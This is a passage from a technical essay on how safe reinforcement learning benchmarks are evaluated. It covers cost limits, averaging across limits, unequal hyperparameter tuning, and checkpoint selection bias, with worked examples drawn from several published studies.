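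The individual wins are fragile, though. PPO-Lagrangian keeps its title on Walker2d at d = 400 only because the other two methods, which earned 20% to 27% more, overshot the limit by 3% and 4%. On Ant at d = 25, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return and lost because its cost was 2.8 too high. The fixed λ for Circle at d = 25 missed in the other direction. Its cost should have been close to 25 but averaged 4.75, in the steep part of the curve, where unused cost is expensive. PID may have won there partly because its rival was badly aimed. (The PID variant had a handicap of its own, since it ran with a single setting and with its response to rising cost switched off.)

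Random variation between runs is also large. On HalfCheetah at d = 400, the fixed λ scores 723 points higher than PID, but their standard deviations are 1,972 and 818. On Ant, both PPO-Lagrangian and PID had lower returns at the looser limit than at the strict one. The best achievable return can't fall when a limit loosens, so those drops must come from poor training.

Noise alone could produce many of these changes of winner. If the winner at each limit were picked at random from the three methods, it would change on two thirds of tasks on average, or between four and five of the seven tasks that had a winner at both limits. It actually changed on six, which is weak evidence that the methods' curves cross. The shapes of the curves are better established because they rest on 2,000 runs, but those runs used PPO with a fixed λ, so they can't show how the three methods would rank. A paper that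 tests only one limit may therefore report a winner that leads only near that limit, if the curves cross, or one that won by chance, if they don't.

Spoor and colleagues recommend that researchers test each task at one limit where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
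| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

None of the limits in this list is 25. The list is a sensible starting point, but the three-way comparison covered only five of its 17 combinations of task and limit (Push at 10 and the running tasks at 400), so this study doesn't show which method wins at the other twelve. The limits also come from curves for PPO. In a smaller test on Circle, with five seeds, SAC (an algorithm that learns from stored experience) produced a curve of a different shape and a worse tradeoff. A limit in the steep region for one algorithm may therefore be in a flat region for another.

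### Limits that can't tell methods apart

Training plain PPO and checking its cost is a quick way to find out whether a limit is binding. By this test, CRAX's limit of 25 isn't binding on the easiest levels of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, or on the second level of Walker Pathway, where PPO's cost is 21.8. Tomilin and colleagues note that the methods differ only in reward on the easiest levels of these two tasks.

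CRAX's summary of wins still counts these cases. PPO's only two wins out of 24 are on the easiest level of Humanoid Height and the second level of Walker Pathway, where it had the highest return. On the Humanoid Height level, its return was 5,230, compared with 2,793 for PPO-Lagrangian. Neither win measures how well any method handles a constraint.

Surprisingly, PPO-Lagrangian does much worse than PPO on a task where the limit shouldn't affect it. One possible cause is that the implementation updates λ using the cost per step. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 is well under 25, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the per-step limit. Early falls could therefore push λ up even when the episode's total cost stays under the limit. Tomilin and colleagues don't test this, and the gap may have some other cause.

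A limit can also be too strict. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, normally give each Safety-Gymnasium task its own cost limit, which is higher for harder navigation tasks. To justify this, they also ran an experiment with a limit of 20 on every task. These are the returns for PPO-Lagrangian, which they used as a reference:

| Task | Task's own limit | Return at that limit | Return at d = 20 |
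|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

(Goal's own limit is already 20.) They report that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for all four methods, making the methods indistinguishable. "Near zero" slightly overstates the drop for PPO-Lagrangian, which kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button. But the methods did become much harder to tell apart. On Push, three of the four had returns between 1.77 and 1.90, whereas the same three had ranged from 3.20 to 4.77 at a limit of 35.

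On Push, the winning method also changes with the cost limit if the limit is applied strictly. At 35, the best feasible method was PbCRL, Li and colleagues' method, which learns what counts as unsafe from comparisons between pairs of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward but had an average cost of 36.2. At 20, PPO-Lagrangian was just inside the limit with 19.8, and PbCRL was just outside with 20.7. These margins are small compared with the standard deviations of cost between runs at the limit of 35, which were 3 to 5.

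On the running tasks, a limit four times as loose raised PPO-Lagrangian's return by 7% at most. The limit was still binding, or at least still influenced the agent, since costs rose with it from about 5 to about 20, but meeting the tighter limit reduced return only slightly. On Walker2d, the gain of 18 points is much smaller than the standard deviation of 142, so the return lost under the tighter limit is hard to distinguish from zero.

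A slope depends on the units of reward, so comparing slopes between tasks takes some care. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the curve 100 times steeper without changing the task. From the returns above and the matching costs, the slope is about 11.5 points of return per unit of cost on HalfCheetah and about 0.18 on Push, a ratio of more than 60. As a share of the return at the looser limit, though, a unit of cost corresponds to 0.4% on HalfCheetah and 3.8% on Push, so the proportional loss of return from reducing cost is about nine times as large on Push. Spoor and colleagues call the running tasks more restrictive because their curves are generally steeper, but they also attribute the steepness to differences in scale, which weakens the comparison.

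Li and colleagues are right that one cost limit can't suit every task. Setting a separate limit for each task avoids limits so loose that they constrain nothing or so strict that no method can meet them, but it gives researchers another choice to make. A team that tries several limits and publishes the one at which its own method does best can produce a win from noise alone. Fixing the limits before training the new method, from a published list or from PPO's cost on each task, removes most of that freedom.

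Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit on CRAX, training PPO-Lagrangian with d = 15, 25 and 35. They found that it adapted to each limit, and that tightening the limit by 10 lowered the return much more than loosening it by 10 raised it. This fits a curve in which return flattens out as the limit loosens, so small changes matter more when the limit is strict. But they tested only one safe method, so their results don't show whether the ranking on CRAX would change with the limit. This matters because P3O's lead in number of wins comes entirely from results at d = 25.

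### Averaging over several limits

DSRL, the suite for learning from recorded episodes, already tests every method at three limits. The trouble is in how it combines them. Liu and colleagues divide each measured cost by its limit,

$$\text{normalised cost}=\frac{C+\epsilon}{d+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when d = 0. They then average the result over the three limits, and a method counts as safe on a task if the average is below 1.

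Suppose a method's costs are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.7 times the three limits. The average is 0.97, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeds one limit by 70%. A cost far below a loose limit makes up for one far above a strict limit. This makes no sense in a real application, because a factory that needs a cost below 20 gains nothing when the method stays well below the limit in another factory that allows 80.

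A method can pass without responding to the limit. If the limits are 20, 40 and 80 and a policy has a cost of 34 at each of them, its normalised costs are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425, which average 0.99. In general, a policy with a constant cost passes if that cost is below the harmonic mean of the limits, which is 34.3 in this example.

DSRL's results include a method of this kind, BC-All, which imitates all the recorded episodes, safe and unsafe, without using the cost limit. On PointGoal1 its normalised cost averaged 0.95 across the three limits, so it counts as safe. Unless those limits were very close together, its cost must have been above the strictest one.

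Averaging normalised costs across limits can hide a violation, and averaging the returns as well makes this worse. A method that breaks the strictest limit usually earns a higher return there than one that respects it, which raises its average. It can then beat a competitor that met all three limits, while the table shows both as safe. Conversely, a method with normalised costs of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3 averages 1.03 and counts as unsafe, even though it met two of the three limits.

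Liu and colleagues sensibly used several limits to test whether a method adapts to different safety requirements, and they point out that earlier studies tested only one. Reporting the return and cost at each limit separately would answer this question without new experiments, but it would make the table three times as large. If space is short, the largest of the three normalised costs is a better test of safety than the average, because it is at most 1 only when the method meets every limit. In the first example, it would be 1.7.

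### When one limit is enough

An engineer might reply that this is irrelevant in practice. If a warehouse operator's insurer allows two collisions per thousand hours, the operator needs the method that earns the most within that limit, not a curve that also shows how each method performs at ten times as many collisions.

One cost limit can be enough for a decision about a particular application. The limit has to come from the application and be fixed before anyone sees the results. The cost has to measure what the requirement is about, so 25 steps of contact with virtual hazards can't stand in for an insurer's collision rate. The conclusion has to apply only to that application. If the limit turns out to be non-binding, the operator still learns that a method without safety training would be enough, but the test doesn't show which safe method is better.

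Even then, it may be worth training at more than one limit. PPO-Lagrangian steers towards its target, so a run with its limit set exactly at the requirement can easily end up slightly above it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. The return lost to that safety margin depends on the slope of the curve just below the requirement, which can't be measured from a single run at the required limit.

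Most benchmark papers claim that a new method is better in general, not just for one operator's requirement, and they usually take their cost limit from earlier papers. Because readers' requirements are unknown, it seems like a reasonable minimum to test each task at two binding limits, one where meeting the limit reduces reward a lot and one where it reduces reward only a little. If the same method wins at both, the result is more likely to hold for a reader with a different requirement. If the winner changes, the paper should report both results, each with its limit.

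## Hyperparameter tuning and unequal tuning effort

After choosing a safety measure and a cost limit, a team still has to set the hyperparameters, which are settings that aren't learned during training, such as the learning rate. Tuning means training with several combinations of settings and keeping the one that works best. If a team tunes its own method but leaves the baselines at their defaults, its method can win without being better. Suppose two methods both score 12 at their default settings and 18 at their best ones. A team that tunes only one of them will report a 50% improvement.

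Unequal tuning can happen without intent to mislead. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to designer bias. Researchers spend months adjusting their own method and know what to change when it fails, but they know the baselines far less well. In the paper's example, a new method called DeepQ seems much better than the well-known algorithm DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft, but DQN was running with default settings tuned for another task. Retuning DQN for the landing task improved its results so much that the comparison no longer supported DeepQ.

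Trying more hyperparameter settings also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Even if all the settings are equally good, the best of 100 noisy scores will probably be higher than the best of two. This selection bias tends to raise the reported score of whichever method was tried with more settings.

### What should tuning maximise?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the obvious target for tuning is the return. In safe reinforcement learning, someone has to decide how cost enters the choice. Writing R(h) and C(h) for the return and cost measured with settings h, there are three natural targets:

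| Target | What tuning maximises | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Return alone | R(h) | One that breaks the limit, if doing so pays |
| Return minus a penalty | R(h) − w·max(0, C(h) − d) | One that breaks the limit only if each unit of excess cost earns more than w |
| Best measured-feasible return | R(h), among settings with C(h) ≤ d | One just inside the limit, sometimes by luck |

These targets can lead to very different policies from the same experiments. In their work on CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of PPOSauté, a method that lets the agent observe how much of its cost allowance is left. On the arm-reaching task Reacher Reach, one setting gave a return of 194.4 at a cost of 102.2, about four times the limit of 25. The best feasible setting gave a return of 34.4 at a cost of 11.4. Tuning for return alone selects the first setting, while tuning for the best feasible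 return selects the second. The penalty target selects the first if w is below about 2.1 and the second if w is above that.

The feasibility rule seems right here, but it does badly with P3O on Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal. P3O's best setting had a return of 82.1 at a cost of 25.9. The best setting with a measured cost of at most 25 had a return of 38.0. A strict rule therefore gives up more than half the return to remove 0.9 of excess cost, which could easily be noise with three seeds. The penalty target would keep the better policy for any w below 49. A weight of 10 would give a sensible answer in both cases, but nobody could have known that before running the experiments, and a weight that suits one task's reward scale may not suit another's.

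Strict feasibility is especially awkward for methods like PPO-Lagrangian, which steer cost towards the limit d. Many of their settings finish within a few tenths of d, so which ones qualify depends largely on noise. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's best setting earned 81.2 at a cost of 24.9, and the same setting gave PPO-PID 81.4 at a cost of 25.1. Under the strict rule, the first result qualifies and the second does not, so PPO-PID has to use its next best setting, which earned 75.3. A table would then show PPO-Lagrangian ahead by about 6 points because of a difference of 0.2 in measured cost.

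A small tolerance would fix this. If tuning accepted any measured cost up to 26, all three PPO-based methods would keep their best settings on Point Push, and PPOSauté's reckless policy would still fail. The team would have to set the tolerance before the sweep, apply it to every method, and still compare the final results with d itself. It should also publish the target it used. If a team tunes its own method for return and the baselines for feasibility, the comparison is unfair even if every method gets the same number of tuning runs.

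### How one PPO setting changed the ranking on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues took their default PPO settings from Brax, a simulation library whose defaults suit robots running without safety constraints. To see how much this mattered, they varied one setting at a time on the easiest levels of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds per setting. They tested general settings, such as the learning rate, in runs of 300 million steps, and each method's own safety settings in runs of 500 million steps.

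The largest change on Point Push came from PPO's clip setting, ε. With ε = 0.3, the training objective gives no extra credit for making a good action more than 30% likelier than it was before the update. With ε = 0.1, the credit stops at 10%. These are the returns, with costs in brackets:

| Clip setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 25.3 (24.6) | 31.4 (25.2) | 34.0 (25.3) |
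| 0.2 | 74.7 (25.1) | 75.3 (24.9) | 66.7 (25.4) |
| 0.1 | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 82.1 (25.9) |

FOCOPS has no clip setting. With its default settings, it had a return of 50.3 and a cost of 24.2, so it beats all three methods in the first row and loses to all three in the other rows.

The main CRAX results use 0.3. In those results, FOCOPS has the highest return of any safe method on all three levels of Point Push, which accounts for half of its six wins in the whole benchmark. Someone reading them could reasonably conclude that FOCOPS handles the constraint better when there is a block to push. But at least on the easiest level, its lead over the PPO-based methods depends on an ordinary PPO setting that has nothing to do with safety. (The sweep didn't cover the harder levels.)

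The same setting seems to have hurt unconstrained PPO too. In the main results, its return on this level was 64.5, at a cost of 227.7. PPO-Lagrangian with ε = 0.1 reached a return of 81.2 while staying within the cost limit, in runs 40% shorter. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so unconstrained PPO must have been learning poorly.

The safety-specific settings mattered less. Changing the step size for λ moved PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push between 23.7 and 39.4, a much smaller range than the clip setting produced. Cost varied even less than return. Across both sweeps, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS finished with costs within 2 of the limit in all but two settings on Point Goal and Point Push. Reacher Reach had more exceptions. PPO-Lagrangian's cost there reached 32.0 without the entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable actions that encourages exploration,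 and P3O's reached 49.8 with a low learning rate.

An acceptable cost is weak evidence that a method has been well tuned. A team that checks only whether its PPO-Lagrangian baseline meets the limit could see a cost of 24.6, decide that the baseline works, and never discover that better tuning could triple its reward.

FOCOPS deserves some tuning too. The next table compares the two methods at their defaults and at the best feasible setting from the sweep of general settings:

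| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, default | FOCOPS, default | PPO-Lagrangian, best | FOCOPS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 50.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 112.9 | 117.3 | 116.8 |

At the default settings, FOCOPS leads on all three tasks. After tuning, the methods are practically tied on two tasks and PPO-Lagrangian is far ahead on the third. This doesn't settle which method is better, because changing FOCOPS's own settings in the longer runs raised its return to 71.2 on Point Push and 131.0 on Reacher Reach, and the sweep didn't include the lower clip settings for runs of that length.

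### Earlier evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning

Researchers had found similar problems in work that measured only return. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) varied the settings of three common algorithms, including PPO, and found that nearly every setting had a large effect on some task. Researchers rarely tuned PPO's clip setting at the time, yet it could determine whether a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk.

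They also showed that tuned settings can perform much worse on new seeds. In one experiment, an automatic search tuned PPO for Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and a lower score is better. The settings chosen with one tuning seed averaged 70.6 on that seed and 341.3 on ten new ones. Using five tuning seeds didn't help this search, and the average rose from 79.3 to 465.1. With random search and three tuning seeds, it rose only from 88.2 to 98.8. A paper that reports its own method on the tuning seeds and the baselines on new ones could easily show a large lead even if its method is no better.

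Tuning can also rank methods in the wrong order when every method is treated the same way. To measure how often this happens, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs per setting on each task to get a reliable ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these runs. When each algorithm was tuned separately for each task with three runs per setting, the order was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 7% on an easier pole-balancing task. With 30 runs per setting, the error rate on Acrobot was still 22%.

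Some low-budget designs were much worse than others. One tuned on two randomly chosen tasks with three seeds, then tested the chosen settings on all six tasks. It ranked the algorithms correctly overall in only about 40% of simulated experiments, even though the final test used 250 seeds. The paper's proposed benchmark also tunes with three seeds, but it uses all six tasks to choose one setting for each algorithm. It produced the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulations. Extensive testing therefore can't make up for tuning on too few tasks, a problem that may also affect a safe reinforcement learning paper that tunes on one navigation task and reports results on eight.

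### Remedies and what they cost

There are five main remedies, and they answer different questions:

| Remedy | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets | Which method is better after the same tuning effort? | Tuning runs for every baseline |
| Separate tuning and test seeds | How well do the chosen settings work in new runs? | New runs of the chosen settings |
| One setting across tasks | How well does a method work without retuning for each task? | A sweep on every task, and lower scores |
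| Results over the whole range of settings | What should a user expect without tuning? | Very many runs |
| Sensitivity score | How much does performance depend on tuning for each task? | Nothing beyond a full sweep on every task |

An equal tuning budget gives each method the same number of hyperparameter settings, with the same number of seeds and training steps per setting. If one method has one hyperparameter and another has two, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests, for example, testing six values for the first method and a three-by-two grid for the second. Tuning the baselines adds most of the compute. With 20 settings, three seeds and eight tasks, each method needs 480 tuning runs, so four baselines need 1,920. In CRAX, a 500-million-step PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. At that speed, the baseline runs would take about 17 days on one GPU,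 which is feasible for many laboratories, but slower simulators would make it impractical.

A fair tuning budget has to specify the search procedure as well as the number of runs, because some procedures find good settings in far fewer runs than others. Eimer and colleagues compared automatic tuning with the published settings of IDAAC, a method for playing video games. Those settings had taken 810 tuning runs to find, and the best automatic search tool matched or slightly beat them with at most 64.

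The team chooses settings using one group of seeds, the tuning seeds, then retrains with new test seeds and reports only the new runs. This adds little compute, because only the chosen settings need retraining. In safe reinforcement learning, it also catches settings that met the cost limit by luck. If the new runs exceed the limit with an average cost of 27, the team has to report 27, because going back for another setting that passes would turn the test seeds into tuning seeds.

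The new runs give an unbiased estimate for the chosen settings, but those settings may not be the best. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that narrow error bars from a large final test can hide this uncertainty. It suggests resampling the tuning runs many times and choosing the settings again each time, which shows how much the tuned score depends on which settings happened to be chosen.

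**One setting across tasks.** The cross-environment benchmark has four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task with a few seeds.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1.
3. Pick the setting with the highest average over all tasks.
4. Rerun that setting on every task with many new seeds.

Tuning a single setting for all six small tasks took 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with about 2,208 for tuning each task separately with ten runs per setting. Scores are lower, in some cases by almost 0.4 on the common scale, because the same setting has to suit every task. DeepQ did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks with its single setting, a weakness that was not visible when each task was tuned separately.

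Averaging cost over tasks would hide violations, just as averaging over limits does, so the chosen hyperparameter setting should have to meet the limit on every task, within the tolerance.

Another option is to average results over all the settings instead of picking the best. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, did this for SPIN, a method for updating a policy safely while its environment changes. "Safe" here means that an update is no worse than an existing trusted policy, such as a doctor's initial prescription, so there is no cost limit. They ran 1,000 randomly drawn settings for each algorithm, on two simulated tasks and at four speeds of change. They averaged the results because the best setting shows what an algorithm can achieve rather than what it is likely to achieve.

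That is a good argument when the user is a hospital that can't run hundreds of trials on patients. But with ten trials per setting, the recommendation task alone took 80,000 runs for the two main algorithms, which is feasible only when each run takes little compute. The average also depends on the range of settings, and a range full of implausible values can make a good method look bad.

The CRAX sweep shows that comparing methods at their best settings can give a different result from comparing their averages. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS were practically tied at their best feasible settings. Averaged over all settings, FOCOPS earned about 100 and PPO-Lagrangian about 56. FOCOPS also met the limit in all nine of its settings, compared with eight of eleven for PPO-Lagrangian. On this task, FOCOPS is probably the better choice for someone who can't tune, but someone who can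 has little reason to prefer either method.

**Sensitivity scores.** Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method gains from separate tuning on each task. If Γ(e, h) is its score on task e with settings h, on a common scale, then its sensitivity is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h),$$

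where E is the set of tasks. The first term is the average score with the best settings for each task, and the second is the average score with the best single setting. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85, either setting alone gives 0.6, and the sensitivity is 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO and several common modifications of it, using 625 hyperparameter settings, five tasks and 200 runs of each combination. This took 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of GPU time, but a team that has already done a full sweep can calculate sensitivity without more runs. Every modification that clearly raised the tuned return also raised sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than the return did. Part of a published improvement may therefore reflect a greater reliance on tuning.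 They also count how many hyperparameters a user has to tune for each task to reach 95% of the best score, because tuning one hyperparameter is much easier than tuning ten.

The score has two limitations for safe reinforcement learning. It covers only return, so a team would need a separate figure for how far cost exceeds the limit when one setting is used for every task. Low sensitivity also doesn't mean that the default settings are good. A clip setting of 0.1 was the best or close to the best for PPO-Lagrangian on all three tasks in the CRAX sweep, so the algorithm's sensitivity there would be low, even though its default clip setting was a poor choice.

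### Do tuned settings carry over to another cost limit?

A method tested at two cost limits may need separate tuning for each. On CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to limits of 15 and 35 with the settings used for 25, but Tomilin and colleagues didn't repeat the sweep at those limits, so other settings might have earned more reward there.

Settings such as the clip and the learning rate seem fairly likely to carry over to a different cost limit, since they mainly affect how steadily the policy learns. The settings that control λ seem less likely to. Since cost can't fall below zero, PPO-Lagrangian can lower λ by at most ηd per update. With η = 0.01, that is 0.25 at a limit of 25 but only 0.05 at a limit of 5. If λ climbs too high early in training, it may take five times as long to come back down at the stricter limit, and the agent may stay overcautious until then. A stricter limit also tends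 to need a larger λ, but CRAX's version of SAC-Lagrangian caps λ at 2, so it can't enforce any limit that needs a higher value.

A partial check would take only nine runs per method and task. A team could take the three best settings from its sweep at one limit and retrain each at the other limit with three seeds. If the same setting is best at both limits, a second full sweep is probably unnecessary. If the order changes, the team should tune every method again at the new limit. The worst option is to tune the new method at a limit of 10 while the baselines keep settings chosen for 25, because that makes the tuning unequal again even if every method was once tuned with care.

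## Choosing which checkpoint and which runs to report

Even with every setting fixed, the policy changes with each update during training. Teams usually save a copy at intervals, so one run may leave twenty or more checkpoints with different returns and costs, and training with several seeds multiplies that number. A results table has room for one return and one cost per method, so the team needs a rule for getting those two numbers from the checkpoints.

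| Rule | What goes in the table | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Results of the final policy of each run | Cost depends partly on when training stopped |
| Final average | Mean over the last part of training | Violations and slack cancel out |
| Best checkpoint | Highest return at any checkpoint | The highest score is partly luck |
| Best measured-feasible checkpoint | Highest return among checkpoints with a measured cost of at most d | Favours policies whose measured cost came out too low |
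| Best runs | Results of the top run or runs | Leaves out the failures |

Safety Gym and CRAX both report the last checkpoint. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training (1.75 million of 35 million steps). Neither rule uses the results to choose checkpoints. The other three do, which creates selection bias.

### How taking the maximum inflates a score

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints that all have a true return of 15, and each is evaluated with a standard error of 1. The highest of the 20 measured returns will be about 16.9 on average. If a second method's checkpoints also have a true return of 15 but are evaluated with a standard error of 2, its highest measured return will average about 18.7. The second method would appear 11% better in the table only because its scores are noisier. Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so the highest-scoring one may well be better than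 the rest, but its score will still tend to be too high.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. A method called CURL seemed to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's published score was the maximum of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. Their own comparison, with 100 runs of each method per game, strongly favoured DER.

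For each game, SUNRISE's published score came from the best of eight hyperparameter settings, with three runs per setting. To imitate this, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" gave DER a dummy hyperparameter that changed nothing and took the best of eight settings. The paper concluded that reporting maximum scores could explain most of the gains of CURL and SUNRISE over DER.

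Selection bias can also arise when the candidates are whole algorithms. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of standard algorithms, with a budget of 240 candidate programs per search, and kept the program with the best score. It then evaluated the winning programs again on nine tasks using PPO or DQN. Scores fell on seven tasks, by between 0.001 and 0.071 on a normalised scale, and rose on two. Selection bias would tend to make scores fall on re-evaluation, but the count alone is modest evidence of it, because seven or more falls out of nine would happen by chance about 9% of the time without any bias. The paper reports the new scores instead of those used to select the programs.

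Reporting each method's best checkpoint distorts a comparison much less when it is done for every method. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which trains language models by reinforcement learning, reports the best checkpoint for every method and then repeats the comparison at a fixed point in training. Picking the best checkpoint had added 1.98 points to the baselines on average and 1.71 to the paper's own methods. The main leads remained at the fixed point, although the order changed in several comparisons where the gap was less than a point. The increases nearly cancel when the methods have similar amounts of noise and similar numbers of checkpoints, but they may not when one method is much less stable than another.

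### Checkpoints that only look feasible

In safe reinforcement learning, picking the checkpoint with the highest return among those whose measured cost is within the limit adds a second bias. Some checkpoints meet the limit only because the evaluation underestimated their cost.

Suppose all 20 checkpoints of a run have a true cost of 27 and the limit is d = 25, so none of them is feasible. Costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 15, and the team tests each checkpoint on ten independent episodes. The measured average then has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7, which is more than twice the gap between the true cost and the limit. If the measured averages follow a normal distribution, whose cumulative probability is Φ, the chance that one checkpoint looks feasible is

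$$P(\hat C\le 25)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{25-27}{15/\sqrt{10}}\right)=\Phi(-0.42)\approx 0.337,$$

and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

$$1-(1-0.337)^{20}\approx 0.9997.$$

The team will almost certainly find a checkpoint to report as safe. It will probably look comfortably safe, too, since the checkpoints that pass have an average measured cost of about 22. More episodes help, but it takes a lot of them:

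| Episodes per checkpoint | Standard error | Chance that one checkpoint looks feasible | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 34% | 99.97% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 9% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.001% | 0.02% |

The calculation assumes that each checkpoint gets its own episodes. If all 20 are tested on the same ten layouts, an easy set makes them all look safer. The chance of a false pass is then between 34% and 99.97%.

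The rule can also select an infeasible policy when feasible ones are available. Suppose instead that ten of the checkpoints have a true cost of 23 and a return of 15, and the other ten have a true cost of 27 and a return of 16. Assume for simplicity that the team measures returns exactly. The rule selects an infeasible checkpoint whenever at least one of them has an estimated cost within the limit, because its return is higher. With ten evaluation episodes per checkpoint, this happens about 98% of the time. Policies that take more risk often earn higher returns, so choosing the highest return tends to select policies whose cost was underestimated.

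With so few episodes, no selection cut-off, however strict, reliably separates policies within the cost limit from those over it. If the team requires a measured cost at least one standard error below the limit, the chance of a false pass in the original example is still about 80%. A margin of two standard errors lowers it to about 14%, but a policy with a true cost of 20, well within the limit, would then pass only 17% of the time.

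### Oscillation, the last checkpoint and the final average

Reporting the last checkpoint avoids selection bias, but PPO-Lagrangian's cost tends to oscillate around the cost limit d. Suppose the true cost follows a sine wave between 15 and 35, with d = 25. If training stops at a random point in the wave, the last policy exceeds the limit half the time, and its cost is above 30 a third of the time. Training slightly longer could bring the cost below the limit without making the method any better.

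More seeds don't necessarily solve this. If the costs of different runs oscillate out of phase, the average cost over ten runs will be close to the limit of 25, even though about half the policies exceed it. If the costs oscillate in phase, perhaps because every run starts with the same λ and violates the limit early on, all ten runs stop at a similar point in the cycle and have the same error.

The problem also appears in small experiments with far less noise than a robot simulator. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method oscillated, so its final policy violated the constraint. Two modified methods damped or nearly eliminated the oscillation, and their final policies satisfied the constraint.

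The last policy is a weak point because the usual theoretical guarantees for these methods don't cover it. PPO-Lagrangian is a primal-dual method, which means it updates the policy and λ together. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of all the policies produced during training. The mixture can meet the limit on average while individual policies in it violate the limit badly. To use the mixture, an engineer would have to store every policy and draw one at random. In practice, people normally use the final policy instead.

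In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) study the problems caused by error cancellation, where slack in some episodes offsets violations in others. They contrast two ways of adding up violations over a series of policies. The weak sum adds J_C − d for every policy, whether positive or negative. The strong sum adds only the excess over d, as CRAX's cumulative violation does.

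If the cost alternates between 5 and 45 with d = 25, the weak sum is zero after every pair of policies. The strong sum grows by 20 with each pair, because the safe policies can't offset the unsafe ones. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall, then drives overly cautiously in the next episode, which doesn't undo the crash.

Averaging cost over the last part of training has the same flaw as the weak sum. The alternating policies average exactly 25, so the method looks feasible even though no policy in the series has a cost near 25. Its advantages are that it involves no selection and uses many episodes (about 1,750 in a window of 1.75 million steps, if episodes last 1,000 steps). But it describes a stretch of training rather than the one policy a user deploys. If a full oscillation of λ takes longer than the window, the average also depends on timing, as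 the last checkpoint does.

Better algorithms can reduce the problem. Müller and colleagues add a bonus for unpredictable actions and shrink λ slightly at every update, which in the notation used for PPO-Lagrangian becomes

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\tau)\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where τ sets the amount of shrinkage. (Their version also caps λ.) Old violations gradually drop out of λ, so it has less of a backlog to work off when cost returns to the limit. The price is a small bias. When λ settles at a positive value, J_C − d must equal τλ, so with τ = 0.1 and λ = 2 the cost settles at 25.2 and not 25. A smaller τ reduces this excess but also weakens the damping.

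With a suitable choice of τ and step size, the last policy provably approaches the best feasible one. Lu and colleagues have since proved a faster rate for a similar method, in which the number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates. These proofs cover problems with a finite number of states or fairly simple policies, so they don't guarantee anything about PPO-Lagrangian with a neural network. Researchers who use it still have to measure how much the last checkpoints vary.

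One way is to evaluate each of the last ten checkpoints separately and report their average cost together with their average excess over d, counting feasible checkpoints as zero. For the alternating policies, the average cost is 25 and the average excess is 10, so the swings show up in the excess. Each checkpoint needs to be evaluated over enough episodes, because measurement noise alone produces some excess.

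### Reporting only the best runs

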